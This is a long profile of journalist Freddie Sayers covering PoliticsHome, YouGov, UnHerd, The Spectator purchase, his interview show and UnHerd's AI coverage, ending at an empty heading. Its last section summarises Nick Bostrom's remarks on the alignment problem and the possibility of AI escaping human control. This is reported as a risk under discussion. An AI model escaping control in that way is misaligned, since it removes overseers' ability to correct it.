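# Freddie Sayers: his career from YouGov to UnHerd, and how UnHerd came to cover AI

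## From PoliticsHome and YouGov to the head of UnHerd

Freddie Sayers is a British journalist and media executive. At the end of 2026 he is editor-in-chief of UnHerd, a London-based news and opinion website, and chief executive of OQS Media, the company through which the hedge fund manager Paul Marshall owns UnHerd, the weekly magazine The Spectator and the art magazine Apollo. His author page, UnHerd's *Freddie Sayers*, lists both posts. A speaker biography for a 2026 conference, the Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's *Freddie Sayers*, adds that he is the publisher of all three publications and hosts UnHerd's interview show on YouTube. UnHerd has aired arguments about artificial intelligence since 2023, and knowing what jobs he has held makes it easier to judge how far those arguments reflect his own choices.

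His published biographies start in 2008 and name no school, university or earlier job. In March 2024 he was a guest on The Sacred, a podcast from the religion think tank Theos. The episode summary, *Freddie Sayers on Political Tribalism and Questioning the Status Quo* (2024), mentions an "unconventional path into political journalism" without describing it.

### PoliticsHome

PoliticsHome went online in April 2008, mainly as an aggregator. Its staff followed newspapers, broadcasters and blogs and collected links to the day's political stories for readers in and around Parliament. Stephan Shakespeare, a founder of the polling company YouGov and once a campaign manager for the Conservative politician and novelist Jeffrey Archer, financed the site. In launch week, Smithson (2008) reported in *What do we think of PoliticsHome?* that Shakespeare wanted it to be the "Bloomberg of politics".

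The site's other attraction was the Phi100, a panel of political insiders who regularly gave predictions. Mike Smithson, who ran a political betting blog, couldn't quite see the point of it. The panelists had no money at stake, and a day after a YouGov poll put Boris Johnson 13 points ahead in the race for London mayor, their opinion was still drifting away from Johnson while the betting moved sharply his way. Smithson also complained that nobody seemed to have updated the site early that morning, though he wanted the site to succeed.

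Sayers's own biographies call him the founder of PoliticsHome, but "co-founder" is more exact. In 2010 Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, called him "editor and co-founder" and credited him and Shakespeare jointly. Shakespeare owned all of the site until September 2009, when Lord Ashcroft, the deputy chairman of the Conservative Party, took a controlling stake.

The Observer columnist Andrew Rawnsley resigned as PoliticsHome's editor-in-chief over the sale, and at least 21 left-leaning members of the panel also left, according to Eaton (2009), in *PoliticsHome can remain impartial*. They objected that a site promoted as non-partisan could not belong to a senior party figure. George Eaton, who had worked there, thought the danger was small because PoliticsHome carried links and polls but no opinion columns, so a partisan owner had little to slant. He conceded that the site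 might come to give less weight to stories that embarrassed Ashcroft, and thought the left-leaning members' departure made this more likely. Beckett (2009), in *PoliticsHome*, called the affair minor but said it should still concern anyone interested in political journalism.

PoliticsHome had polled its own panel about its new owner and found 42% confident that Ashcroft's investment would not change the editorial line. The left-wing blog Left Foot Forward then counted twenty of the resignations as votes of no confidence and published a revised figure of 33%. In the comments under Left Foot Forward's *PoliticsHome's impartiality in doubt* (2009), Sayers replied that the new number had "no meaning whatsoever". PoliticsHome weighted each result so that left-leaning, right-leaning, Liberal Democrat and non-aligned panellists always made up the same shares, and adding twenty votes from the left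 upset that balance. Some of the people who resigned had already voted in the survey. Despite its name, the Phi100 panel had about 200 members, and only about 70 had taken part that day, so nobody knew what the other 130 thought.

Will Straw, replying for the blog, accepted the first two points and amended the headline, but maintained that a resignation amounted to a vote. Sayers was right about the arithmetic, but weighting corrects only how much each group counts. If the left-leaning members who distrust the owner are the ones who quit, those who stay are counted as representing the whole left, and the result overstates trust. Sunder Katwala, the sharpest critic in the thread, raised a similar concern. He agreed that the resignations could not simply be added in, but calculated that confidence stood at 78% on the right and must be below about 20% among everyone else. He wanted independent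 experts to judge whether the panel was still broadly representative. He complained on Left Foot Forward that Sayers had called such questions rational and then answered none of them.

In September 2010 the site hired Paul Waugh, deputy political editor of the Evening Standard, as its editor. Sayers became executive editor, responsible for expansion plans and editorial direction. While at PoliticsHome he also wrote for The Times, The Daily Telegraph, Prospect, the Evening Standard and The Spectator, according to a biography from the festival HowTheLightGetsIn.

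The site had readers in Parliament but hardly any income. Dods' *Acquisition* (2011) reports that the site took in about £0.1 million in 2010 and lost £0.5 million before tax. In this stock exchange notice, dated 1 July 2011, the political publisher Dods announced that it had bought PoliticsHome from two of Ashcroft's companies. Dods paid nothing up front and promised at most £2 million in 2014 if certain revenue targets were met. Ashcroft was on both sides of the deal, since he also had a substantial interest in Dods. He bought the site back eleven years later, when Dods had become Merit Group and he was its largest shareholder. Press Gazette's *Lord Ashcroft’s Political Holdings to buy Politics Home* (2022) reports that his private company Political Holdings agreed to pay £4.5 million for PoliticsHome and a bundle of magazines, events and training businesses. By then Sayers had been at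 UnHerd for three years.

### YouGov

His next job was at YouGov, another of Shakespeare's companies. YouGov is best known for election polls, but it makes most of its money by selling survey data to businesses. It collects the data from an online panel, which had almost 4 million members worldwide by the time of YouGov's *Annual Report and Accounts 2015* (2015). Clients can commission their own surveys or subscribe to standing products such as BrandIndex, which tracks how the public sees particular brands, and Profiles, which describes the people who like a given brand, celebrity or party. Political polling was only a small part of the business, the company said in results that Research Live (2015) reported, though it drew disproportionate attention, especially when the polls were wrong. Shakespeare still runs YouGov at the end of 2026. Wayne Levings of the research group Kantar takes over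 as chief executive in February 2027, according to Research Live's *Kantar’s Wayne Levings named as next YouGov CEO* (2026).

A polling company has a use for an editor-in-chief because free stories about its data advertise the data. Edison Group's investor research paper *Permissioned, connected big data* listed YouGov's public reputation as an authoritative source among the core elements of the company's value. One can largely infer what the job involved day to day from the articles listed on his staff page, YouGov's *Freddie Sayers*. He introduced a redesigned website and the Election Centre, YouGov's section for the 2015 general election, and wrote up the Nowcast, a running estimate of how many seats each party would win. He also wrote many lighter articles, most of them apparently meant to show off Profiles, on subjects such as the typical cannabis smoker, whether your dream home makes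 you a bath person or a shower person, and what David Bowie's fans had in common.

The 2015 election went badly for the whole polling industry. YouGov's last poll before the vote had Labour and the Conservatives level on 34%. The Conservatives won by 37.7% to 31.2%, according to *Polling Error in the 2015 UK General Election*, the company's own inquiry by Rivers and Wells. Sayers had written pieces headed "Welcome to the Stalemate Election" and "Computer says... neck and neck". He concluded that pollsters needed more online polling. In January 2016 he argued on YouGov's site that only online polls had the tools to correct the errors of 2015. On 28 June, five days after the referendum on EU membership, he declared that the online polls had been right, because they alone had shown Brexit to be a real possibility. This was a weaker claim than having forecast the result, and it came from a company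 that sells online polls. But he had taken the possibility of Brexit seriously before the vote. In February 2016, when most commentators expected an easy win for Remain, he warned on YouGov's site that the Out campaign had turnout on its side.

It is hard to say exactly when he held the post. YouGov published his introduction to the new website in November 2014, and his staff page also lists several older pieces. The last article listed there is dated 1 July 2016. He may have left soon afterwards or stayed on without writing. The biographies give no leaving date and don't cover what he did between leaving and the summer of 2019.

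### UnHerd before and after 2019

Marshall and Tim Montgomerie, a Conservative activist and former Times columnist, launched UnHerd in July 2017, with Montgomerie as editor. Marshall funded it with an endowment, so the site could do without a paywall and did not have to chase clicks, which suited its stated preference for slower journalism. By 2018 it had sorted its articles under seven themes, including religion, groupthink, capitalism and technology, so it already had a place for articles about technology and the people who make it before Sayers arrived.

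Marshall's politics had changed a lot by then. He had been a Liberal Democrat, and in 2004 he co-edited The Orange Book, a collection of essays meant to pull the party towards the centre or centre-right. He left the party over Europe, helped fund the campaign to leave the EU and later gave the Conservatives more than half a million pounds. GB News, an opinionated television channel, launched in 2021. According to Ivor Gaber, a professor of journalism at the University of Sussex, writing on the media law blog Inforrm, Marshall owned 38% of the company and put in £40 million to keep it going.

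Montgomerie left UnHerd in September 2018. Sally Chatterton, who had worked at The Daily Telegraph and The Independent, took over as editor and still held the post when Sayers arrived as executive editor in 2019. His earliest articles on UnHerd are a piece on the Conservative leadership candidate Rory Stewart, published on 13 June 2019, and an interview with the American columnist David Brooks, published four days later. The site was still free at the time. In May 2020 it announced a move to subscriptions, and by October 2022 non-subscribers could read only a limited number of articles. Its other ventures from those years include LockdownTV, a series of video interviews during the pandemic, and the UnHerd Club, a members' club in Westminster.

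Sources disagree about when Sayers became editor-in-chief. In September 2024 *The Spectator heads for civil war*, a diary column in The New World, said he had held the title for five years, which would date it to his arrival. That is almost certainly wrong. He joined as executive editor, and an undated biography from HowTheLightGetsIn still calls him that. A podcast summary from Theos has him as editor-in-chief in March 2024. He was therefore promoted between mid-2019 and March 2024, probably not at the very start, since he was executive editor long enough for a festival to list him under that title. For the early years, and the pandemic interviews in particular, it is safer to describe him as a senior editor and presenter working alongside Chatterton than as the person in overall charge.

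### The Spectator

In the summer of 2024, OQS Media was still a small company. It had UnHerd, the club and its café on Old Queen Street, and CoEditor, a start-up that makes publishing software. That September it bought The Spectator for £100 million.

The magazine had been on the market for more than a year. Lloyds Banking Group had seized it, along with the Telegraph newspapers, from the Barclay family, who had defaulted on a loan of more than £1 billion. The family then settled the debt with money from RedBird IMI, an Abu Dhabi-backed investment fund that expected to take ownership of the titles. The British government blocked the takeover, and RedBird IMI had to sell. Marshall outbid several rivals. He called himself a long-term reader and said OQS would make up for years of underinvestment, in a statement quoted in City AM's *Redbird IMI sells The Spectator to Sir Paul Marshall for £100m*.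 The company also promised that UnHerd and The Spectator would remain separate titles with independent editorial and governance structures.

Sayers announced the same day that he would "remain CEO of the group, and publisher of Spectator and Apollo". He was therefore already chief executive before the purchase. A publisher normally answers for the business side of a magazine and leaves the articles to its editor. If Sayers meant the title in that sense, the arrangement is consistent with the promise. However, the editor of The Spectator now worked for a company whose chief executive edited another of its titles.

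Andrew Neil, who had chaired The Spectator for twenty years, stepped down at once. He wrote that he had seen it as his main duty to protect the magazine's independence, from proprietors as much as anyone, and could not tell whether the new owners would revere it as he had. The New World, in a column openly hostile to Marshall, quoted an unnamed source who predicted a "car crash of office politics" between Sayers and Fraser Nelson, the magazine's editor. The source said Nelson had relied on Neil as a firewall against the owners and would not take orders from a man who knew nothing about magazines. The prediction is weak evidence of how the two men would get on, since it came from one anonymous source with an evident grudge. The change in the magazine's structure is a better reason for concern, and it matches Neil's own worry. The chairman who had stood between owner and editor was gone, and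 the owner's chief executive was now the publisher.

Michael Gove, a former Conservative cabinet minister, has since replaced Nelson as editor. Just after the sale, Gaber wrote on Inforrm that a Marshall-owned press might stay firmly on the right yet do the Conservative Party little good. The New World's *Is the Spectator now a Nigel Farage fanzine?* (October 2026) is consistent with that guess. It accused Gove's magazine of running "yet another puff-piece" about Farage, the leader of the rival party Reform UK. But it is a gossip column in an unfriendly paper, and any shift towards Farage could as easily be Gove's doing as Marshall's or Sayers's.

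The Spectator lost £6.6 million before tax in 2024 and £6.9 million in 2023, according to the accounts Tobitt (2026) reviewed in *Spectator made £6.6m loss in year Paul Marshall paid £100m for title*. (Gaber gave a £2.6 million profit for 2023, but that was the 2022 figure.) Most of the losses came from the sale of the magazine. Lawyers, bankers, receivers and payments to retain staff cost £5 million in 2024 and £6.4 million in 2023. The previous owners bore these costs. Before one-off items, interest, tax and depreciation, the magazine lost about £0.2 million in 2024, after making £1.2 million in 2023.

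Turnover fell 1.6% to £18.1 million because the long sale hurt advertising and events. Circulation income rose 6.7% to £15 million, more than four-fifths of revenue. In June 2025 the magazine moved its subscriptions onto CoEditor, the group's own software, and subscribers have since increased from 94,000 to 103,000. Even so, £100 million was a steep price for a business of this size. OQS valued the magazine's identifiable net assets at £27.9 million and recorded another £77.9 million as goodwill, the amount a buyer pays above the value of those assets.

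UnHerd's own finances are harder to see, because the law does not require OQS to publish a profit and loss account, and it chose not to for 2024, as Tobitt noted. Only the company knows whether subscriptions now cover the cost of the site or Marshall still makes up the difference.

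## The interview show, its formats and the dispute over its openness

Sayers's interview show began on YouTube in 2020 as LockdownTV, while he was still UnHerd's executive editor. When UnHerd added a podcast version that November, it said the show had "started as an inquiry into the pandemic". The episodes were long conversations, mostly with one guest. In the first year, many guests were scientists who disagreed with the policies of their own or other governments.

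### From LockdownTV to UnHerd TV

Some of the best-known guests were Swedish, because Sweden kept its schools open and imposed no mandatory lockdown when most of Europe did. In April 2020 Johan Giesecke, a former Swedish state epidemiologist who was advising the World Health Organization, told Sayers that the differences between countries' death rates would "come out in the wash" whatever their policies. He returned a year later, as promised, to review his prediction, and UnHerd found him "notably more cautious". Anders Tegnell, the state epidemiologist during the pandemic, hoped in July 2020 that immunity would spare Sweden a bad winter. UnHerd acknowledged that this had been too optimistic, but when Tegnell came back in September 2021 he considered himself vindicated on the bigger questions, such as keeping schools open.

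In October 2020 Jay Bhattacharya, Sunetra Gupta and Martin Kulldorff went on the show to launch the Great Barrington Declaration. It proposed protecting the old and the sick while everyone else lived more or less normally and built up immunity. Critics replied that nobody could shield so many vulnerable people. Sayers raised a similar objection when he interviewed Bhattacharya again in August 2021, asking how the plan would have coped with new variants and fading immunity.

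Sayers also interviewed people on the other side of the lockdown debate. Fredrik Elgh, a Swedish virologist, called his country's approach "a huge mistake" in December 2020 and wanted a strict four-week lockdown. Sayers suggested that this meant locking down on and off until most people had been vaccinated, and Elgh agreed that it might. Susan Michie, a psychologist on the British government's scientific advisory committee and a strong supporter of restrictions, appeared in June 2021. Two weeks later Mike Tildesley, one of the government's modellers, discussed why just over 250 Covid patients a day were entering hospital when his committee had forecast more than 600.

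Still, the balance was uneven. Judging by UnHerd's episode summaries, Elgh, Michie and Kirsty Innes, who argued for vaccine passports in a debate, were nearly the only guests between November 2020 and the end of 2021 who wanted tighter rules. Nobody seems to have come on to defend the lockdowns after 2021. Some later titles are also one-sided, such as "Fired by Harvard for getting Covid right", for a 2024 interview with Kulldorff.

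The name LockdownTV last appears in the episode list on 14 July 2021, five days before England was due to reopen, and UnHerdTV first appears that September. UnHerd gives no reason for the change, but the old name no longer suited the programme, which had by then covered the death of Prince Philip, a court ruling on gender-critical beliefs and the decline of Wikipedia.

Sayers clearly opposed lockdowns. His UnHerd articles include "The Covid tiers can't go soon enough" (November 2020), about England's regional restrictions, and "Why Plan B is a mistake" (December 2021), about the government's winter measures. In November 2021 he went to Vienna on the day Austria confined unvaccinated people to their homes, and talked to people on both sides of the rule.

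His strongest attack came on 21 November 2025, in an episode called "The Covid inquiry is a disgrace". The UK's official inquiry, which had cost £200 million, had just published an 800-page report on the government's decisions. According to UnHerd, the report found that Britain had locked down too late and that locking down a week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives. Sayers objected that the report had no chapter on Sweden and paid too little attention to the harm done to children. He asked whether the whole experiment had been a "civilisational error". The next day he interviewed Gupta, who attacked the modelling behind the 23,000 figure. Neither episode had a guest to defend the inquiry.

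His complaint about Sweden has some merit, because comparing an earlier lockdown with a later one in a model cannot show whether Britain needed a lockdown. But Sweden's record doesn't refute the 23,000 figure either. Waiting a week to lock down could have harmed Britain even if there was a better option than locking down, and the two countries differ in many ways besides their policies.

### Formats and hosts

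The long single interview is still the usual format. In October 2024, for example, David Owen, a former Labour foreign secretary who helped found the Social Democratic Party, looked back on sixty years in politics before an audience at the UnHerd Club. UnHerd had previously held its live events in hired rooms, including a pub in Clerkenwell. The club gave it a permanent venue, a café open to the public and a steady supply of talks to film. Sayers told the Canadian news site The Hub that the café was "always sold out" and had become "a big contributor to our bottom line".

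Sayers sometimes interviews two opponents separately. On 17 June 2025, with Israel and Iran at war, John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that Israel was unlikely to stop Iran's nuclear programme and that American involvement would be a catastrophe. Yoram Hazony, an Israeli-American philosopher, then argued from Jerusalem that stopping the programme was realistic and necessary for Israel's survival. UnHerd billed this as a debate, although the guests appeared in separate parts. Each could develop an argument without interruption, but Sayers had to raise the other man's objections. Two months later he hosted Mearsheimer together with the Sunday Times columnist Matthew Syed, who had called Mearsheimer's position on Ukraine "morally deranged" in print.

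Formal debates have teams and a chair. Sayers chaired one on Margaret Thatcher's legacy for the centenary of her birth in October 2025. The journalists Peter Hitchens and Suzanne Moore criticised her legacy, and Michael Gove and the political analyst Reem Ibrahim defended it. Hitchens is a conservative and Moore is a feminist who used to write for The Guardian, so the teams did not simply follow party lines. But Gove edits The Spectator, which Sayers publishes.

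The show can assemble a panel quickly when a story breaks. On 15 November 2025, after President Trump threatened to sue the BBC, Sayers asked the American law professor Burt Neuborne whether Trump could win. Joshua Rozenberg, once the BBC's legal correspondent, discussed the crisis inside the BBC, and Seth Stern of the Freedom of the Press Foundation discussed how such lawsuits affect journalists. Nobody on the panel represented Trump, and these episodes are more like briefings than debates.

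Sayers has also interviewed serving politicians and officials, including a British health secretary, a Ukrainian MP and Russia's deputy representative at the United Nations. His biggest political interview was with the American vice-president, JD Vance, in April 2025. UnHerd described it as Vance's first major interview with a European outlet since taking office. Vance raised the prospect of a trade deal with Britain and talked about whether Europe was independent or a "vassal state". In a follow-up podcast on 16 April, UnHerd's US editor, Sohrab Ahmari, asked Sayers about the interview. UnHerd credited Vance's remarks with a rise in London share prices. The remarks may well have helped, but Trump's tariffs were also unsettling markets that month.

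Sayers doesn't present every episode of the podcast "UnHerd with Freddie Sayers". Florence Read, often billed as Flo, is the most frequent of the other hosts. Her guests have included the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and the anti-democratic writer Curtis Yarvin, and she conducted two interviews about AI in 2023. The contributing editor Jonny Ball, the Washington correspondent Emily Jashinsky and Ahmari have also presented episodes. Sayers therefore doesn't always choose the guests or questions on UnHerd TV.

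Sayers's years at YouGov show most clearly in UnHerd Britain 2023, a polling project he introduced on 30 January of that year. Over the next two months he wrote up results on gender policy in Scotland, belief in conspiracy theories and attitudes to the pandemic. In the last of these articles, "Why doesn't Britain regret lockdown?", he published a poll in which the public disagreed with him. He has brought the same interest in public opinion to the show. In January 2026 he ended a heated debate about an American immigration officer who had shot a woman dead in Minneapolis by asking YouGov's David Montgomery what the public thought.

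Reliable viewing figures for the show are hard to find. UnHerd told The Hub in 2024 that it reached almost 40 million users across all platforms, had more than four million page views a month and had accumulated over 80 million hours of viewing on YouTube. The YouTube figure looks too high. It would require 160 million half-hour viewings, and at the end of 2020 UnHerd claimed only "millions of views" and 110,000 followers. In April 2024, Press Gazette quoted an estimate from the analytics company Similarweb that the website had more than three million visitors a month. That is a large audience for a site of this kind, but the estimate does not cover YouTube.

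### Whose views does it air?

Sayers told The Hub that UnHerd tries to be "open always to the opposing argument", including ideas that people dismiss as fringe and later have to take seriously. He said he had voted Remain, and he rejected the idea that half the population is "deplorable". Oliver Bateman, a columnist who describes himself as centre-left, called UnHerd "among the best in the business" at publishing writers from different camps, though it pays him to write. AllSides, a website that rates the political bias of news outlets, moved UnHerd from "Lean Right" to "Centre" in 2023.

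Samuel Earle argued in The Guardian in October 2023 that UnHerd's range of writers gives convenient cover to right-wing interests, beginning with those of its owner, Paul Marshall. In a passage that The Hub quoted, he wrote that the site likes "nominally leftwing" contributors, and formerly left-wing ones even more, because they seem to prove that the old political tribes have broken up. He also thought its scepticism was selective, saying that it called for calm on climate change but repeatedly sounded the alarm on transgender issues.

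Earle was mainly writing about UnHerd's articles, but many of the show's guests also fit his description. Moore came on in 2020 to explain why she had left The Guardian, and Rosie Duffield in 2024 to explain why she had left the Labour Party. The philosopher Susan Neiman appeared under the title "The true Left is not woke". Other guests from the left criticised something that conservatives also dislike. When YouTube briefly deleted the channel of Novara Media, a left-wing outlet, its editor Ash Sarkar called on Left and Right to unite against censorship by technology companies.

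Others don't fit it at all. Yanis Varoufakis, the left-wing former finance minister of Greece, appeared in eight episodes between 2021 and 2025, attacking the EU, the banks and the owners of the big technology platforms. Harvey Kaye, a historian, complained that Bernie Sanders was too moderate. In New York in November 2025, UnHerd gave supporters of Zohran Mamdani, the socialist candidate for mayor, as many places in a debate as it gave his opponents. Several of Sayers's recent interviews have been uncomfortable for the right. Greg Lukianoff, who runs an American free speech organisation, accused the Trump administration of punishing speech on campuses, and the economist Glenn Loury criticised Elon Musk for promoting white identity politics.

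The show's guests hold a wide range of views on foreign policy, economics and disputes within the American right, but a much narrower range on the subjects Earle named. About ten episodes deal with sex and gender identity, and none of the summaries on UnHerd mentions a guest who defends letting people change their legal sex by declaration. On climate, Bjorn Lomborg called the panic counterproductive and the economist Dieter Helm called net zero a self-delusion. The main exception is Roger Hallam, a founder of the protest group Extinction Rebellion, whom Sayers interviewed in 2021 about the conservative case for joining it.

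This supports Earle's point about selective scepticism better than his point that guests such as Varoufakis provide cover for the rest. A guest list can show which opinions are missing, but not why someone invited Varoufakis. Sayers's claim to air what others shut out is also too broad. It fairly describes the Giesecke interview in April 2020, but is harder to apply to interviews with Richard Dawkins, Steven Pinker or the vice-president of the United States.

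### The Global Disinformation Index

UnHerd has long suspected technology companies of limiting its reach. In December 2020 it wondered whether YouTube was hiding its videos in search results, though it conceded that the accusation was "a bit rich" given how many viewers the platform had brought it. In 2021 Facebook put a "false information" label on an UnHerd article about the theory that Covid had escaped from a laboratory, and apologised after UnHerd complained.

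The dispute over advertising was more serious. The Global Disinformation Index, a British non-profit founded in 2018, rates websites so that advertisers can avoid those it considers harmful. Advertisers rarely choose each site themselves. In *Inside the disinformation industry*, Sayers (2024) explained that UnHerd's advertising agency used Grapeshot, a tool owned by the software company Oracle, to pick suitable sites for each campaign. Grapeshot took in the Index's ratings automatically, and poorly rated sites got very few advertisements.

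Sayers discovered this only after three agencies had told him that UnHerd was earning far less than they expected. Press Gazette reported that one of them, Teads, traced the problem to Oracle and passed on a message from the Index. In early January 2024 the Index reviewed the rating and refused to change it, because the site "continues to have anti-LGBTQI+ narratives". The Index cited three articles. Debbie Hayton, who is transgender, had written that trans people were taking rights from women. The philosopher Kathleen Stock had called the idea that people can change sex a "fiction", and the feminist writer Julie Bindel had described sex-change surgery as "bodily mutilation".

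Sayers estimated, based on what the agencies told him, that the rating left UnHerd with 2% to 6% of the advertising revenue a site with its audience would normally expect. Some brands might have avoided such a combative site anyway. Sayers told Press Gazette that the loss would have put UnHerd out of business if it had depended on advertising. UnHerd survived because it had income from subscriptions. The show also has its own sponsors, including a family-tree service and a seller of cocoa supplements, and these deals presumably bypass the automated system.

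Sayers pointed out that NewsGuard, a rival ratings company, gave UnHerd 92.5% for trustworthiness, ahead of The New York Times on 87.5%. He took the contrast with the Index's rating as proof that such ratings are arbitrary. That doesn't quite follow, because the two companies may measure different things. Clare Melford, the Index's co-founder, had said in a 2021 talk that a statement could be "factually accurate but still extremely harmful". The Index looks for what it calls adversarial narratives as well as falsehoods, so a site could be reliable about facts and still score badly.

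But this makes the word "disinformation" hard to defend. The Index's rules, as Press Gazette described them, require an "intent to mislead". The message about UnHerd identified no false statement or attempt to deceive. It objected to the writers' opinions, and in 2021 a British tribunal had ruled that the law protects people who hold such beliefs from discrimination. The Index had picked the subject on which UnHerd is probably least open to the other side, but one-sided coverage does not in itself show an intent to mislead.

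Another of Sayers's examples was weaker. He criticised Melford for dismissing as "clearly untrue" a Spanish-language headline that she read as saying a third of the people who had died of the Delta variant in Britain were vaccinated. Official figures for the first half of 2021 recorded 42 deaths, of which 12 (29%) were among people who had had both doses. UnHerd later corrected the article because Melford had misread the headline, which claimed two thirds. Even counting people with a single dose, the share was only 45%, so the headline was false and Melford was right to reject it, though not for the reason she gave.

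The Index told Press Gazette that it offered risk assessments to advertisers, who were free to make their own decisions, and that informed buying was "a key tenet of a free market". Advertisers have no duty to fund articles they dislike, but the websites did not seem to receive their ratings, and Press Gazette could not establish how the Index decided appeals. Public funding also weakens the free-market argument, since the Foreign Office had paid the Index £2.6 million since 2019 and the European Union had funded it too.

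Sayers took his complaint to Parliament on 16 April 2024, the day before his article appeared, when he gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee for *The future of news* (2024). His video about the Index drew more than seven million views on X after Musk shared it and demanded that the Index be shut down. David Cameron, then foreign secretary, responded in a letter that bodies the Foreign Office supports should "uphold our values", including free speech, according to Mediaite's *UK Government Pulls Plug On Funding For Global Disinformation Index*. He added by hand, "thanks for pointing this out". By 13 May the Index had removed the names of several funders from its website, some of them linked to the British and American governments, according to UnHerd's *Global Disinformation Index removes funders from website* (2024).

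## How AI entered UnHerd's coverage from 2023

UnHerd's show rarely covered AI before 2025. The podcast list has about 234 entries from January 2023 to 1 June 2026, and ten mention AI in their titles or descriptions. By comparison, eight episodes covered the war in Iran between 2 March and 10 April 2026. Florence Read hosted the first three AI episodes and Sayers the other seven. A later list from UnHerd adds three more AI episodes from the autumn of 2026, all hosted by Sayers.

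| Date | Guests | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Jaron Lanier | Main subject |
| November 2023 | Nick Bostrom | Main subject |
| February 2024 | Lee Fang | Censorship using AI |
| January 2025 | John Rapley, Philip Pilkington | DeepSeek and the stock market |
| June 2025 | Kyle Chan | One of several Chinese industries |
| August 2025 | James Marriott, Jared Henderson | Brief mention in a discussion of reading |
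| September 2025 | Paul Kingsnorth | AI as a possible "Antichrist" |
| December 2025 | Yanis Varoufakis | Deepfakes |
| March 2026 | Helen Thompson | The AI race and the Iran war |
| June 2026 | Michael Knowles, Sohrab Ahmari | The Pope's encyclical on AI |
| Autumn 2026 | Nick Bostrom | Main subject |
| Autumn 2026 | Iain McGilchrist | Main subject |
| Autumn 2026 | Kevin Esvelt | Research on dangerous pathogens |

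The count is rough because it covers only titles and descriptions, so it misses what guests said about AI while discussing something else. It also leaves out a few clearly relevant episodes, such as Chris Miller on the computer chip industry in March 2023 and a November 2026 interview, in UnHerd's newest list, about the resignation of Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. It does include the August 2025 discussion of reading, whose description mentions AI once, alongside smartphones. The count covers one podcast feed, not every UnHerd video, and has a gap in the summer of 2026 because UnHerd's dated entries stop on 19 June and the later lists don't reach back that far. The total of thirteen is therefore a minimum, with two episodes in 2023, one in 2024, five in 2025 and at least five in 2026.

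### Florence Read's three interviews

UnHerd interviewed Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, in May 2023, about five months after the release of ChatGPT. It called the episode "How humanity can defeat AI", but one of the questions for Lanier was whether the problem was the machines or the humans. In his other writing and interviews from that spring, Lanier mostly blames the humans. He sees AI as a tool built from what millions of people have written and drawn, and thinks people will manage it badly if they imagine it as a creature. He most fears that people will use it to confuse one another and drive one another mad.

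Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, then directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024, as the journalist Tom Ough recounts in *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025). He is best known for his work on existential risk and superintelligence. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. UnHerd (2023) released his interview on 10 November, shortly after the British government's AI safety summit and President Biden's executive order on AI. Bostrom told Read that public debate had changed strikingly fast, since politicians had until recently treated the subject as science fiction.

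In UnHerd's transcript, Bostrom explains that an existential catastrophe has to last. The fall of a civilisation might not qualify, because another could arise centuries later, but a worldwide surveillance state that nobody could ever overthrow might, even if everyone survived.

Read asked whether AI had a "totalitarian impulse" built into it, citing chatbots that censor or filter information. Bostrom was more worried about what governments could do with the technology. He said they can already collect phone calls and social media posts in bulk, but they need analysts to go through them, so in practice they can examine only a few suspects. AI would remove that limit, and could estimate what every citizen thinks of the leader and write a separate message to persuade each one. If one large model combined this data with facial recognition, gait recognition and credit card records, governments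 might learn what people were doing and what they intended to do. A powerful enough regime could then "perhaps" make itself impossible to overthrow.

UnHerd titled the video "How AI will lead to tyranny", but Bostrom described permanent tyranny only as a possibility. He said AI would probably make central powers much better at tracking what people think and say. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that Bostrom spent the first 80% of the interview on existential risk in general.

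Bostrom next raised a danger that doesn't depend on a tyrant. He asked how the builders of an arbitrarily powerful AI can make sure that it does what they intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. He separated this from the question of which goals to give an AI, because getting a system to reliably pursue any chosen goal is technically difficult. A method that works on today's models might fail once a system is smarter than the people checking it, and the builders might have to get it right on the first try.

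He would not say when that point might come. He saw no obvious barrier to AI escaping human control within a year or two, though he didn't call that the most likely outcome. He was uncertain partly because of "grokking", in which a model improves slowly while it memorises examples, then very quickly once it picks up the underlying rule. This meant nobody could tell from GPT-4 what its successor could do.

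Bostrom also thought that AI systems might become victims. If they could suffer, they would have a claim to moral consideration, and he thought goals and a lasting sense of self might be enough even without consciousness. He didn't want a future in which most minds were digital and "horribly oppressed". Since everyone would bear the risk of superintelligence whether they liked it or not, he also wanted everyone to share the benefits.

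The last part of the interview got the most attention. Bostrom said it would be "tragic" if nobody ever developed advanced AI, and he had started to worry that public fear might go too far and lead to a permanent ban. But he also told Read that AI was more dangerous than most people realised, and he wanted concern to increase slightly, though not beyond the right level. The Daily Beast misleadingly presented similar remarks as an admission that "AI doomers", people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, were going too far.

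Bostrom's argument against waiting too long depends on the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. If advanced synthetic biology comes first, then molecular nanotechnology, then superintelligence, humanity has to survive three separate risks. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it could deal with the other two. Bostrom gave no figures, but if each technology had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving all three would be about 73%, compared with 90% for AI alone.

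This argument holds only if a superintelligence would protect people from the other two risks, and if hurrying doesn't make AI more dangerous. If haste raised the risk from AI to 30%, the chance of survival would be 70% and the advantage would disappear. Bostrom partly acknowledged this when he said people needed time to prepare for AI.

On 6 February 2024, Read interviewed Lee Fang, an investigative journalist, about his testimony to Congress on the risks of censorship using AI. Fang had been on the show the previous summer to discuss Pfizer's payments to groups that lobbied for vaccine mandates. His testimony overlaps with Bostrom's point about surveillance, because software can check nearly everything people post, whereas human moderators can check only a small share. Censorship was also an existing interest at UnHerd. Read had already raised it with Bostrom, and two months after the Fang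 interview Sayers published his attack on the Global Disinformation Index.

If a government used a perfectly obedient AI to silence its critics, that would be enough to realise Fang's fear. Bostrom would count it as an existential catastrophe only if the regime became permanent. He would also worry about an AI that pursued the wrong goal without anyone misusing it, and this is where he and Lanier disagree most. If AI is only a tool, the way to make it safer is to change how people build and use it, but that won't be enough if AI can act against the wishes of careful and well-meaning people.

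Bostrom didn't think people had to choose between such worries. He complained in the interview that people "love to form tribes" around one danger and attack those who care about another.

### Markets, China and the war in Iran

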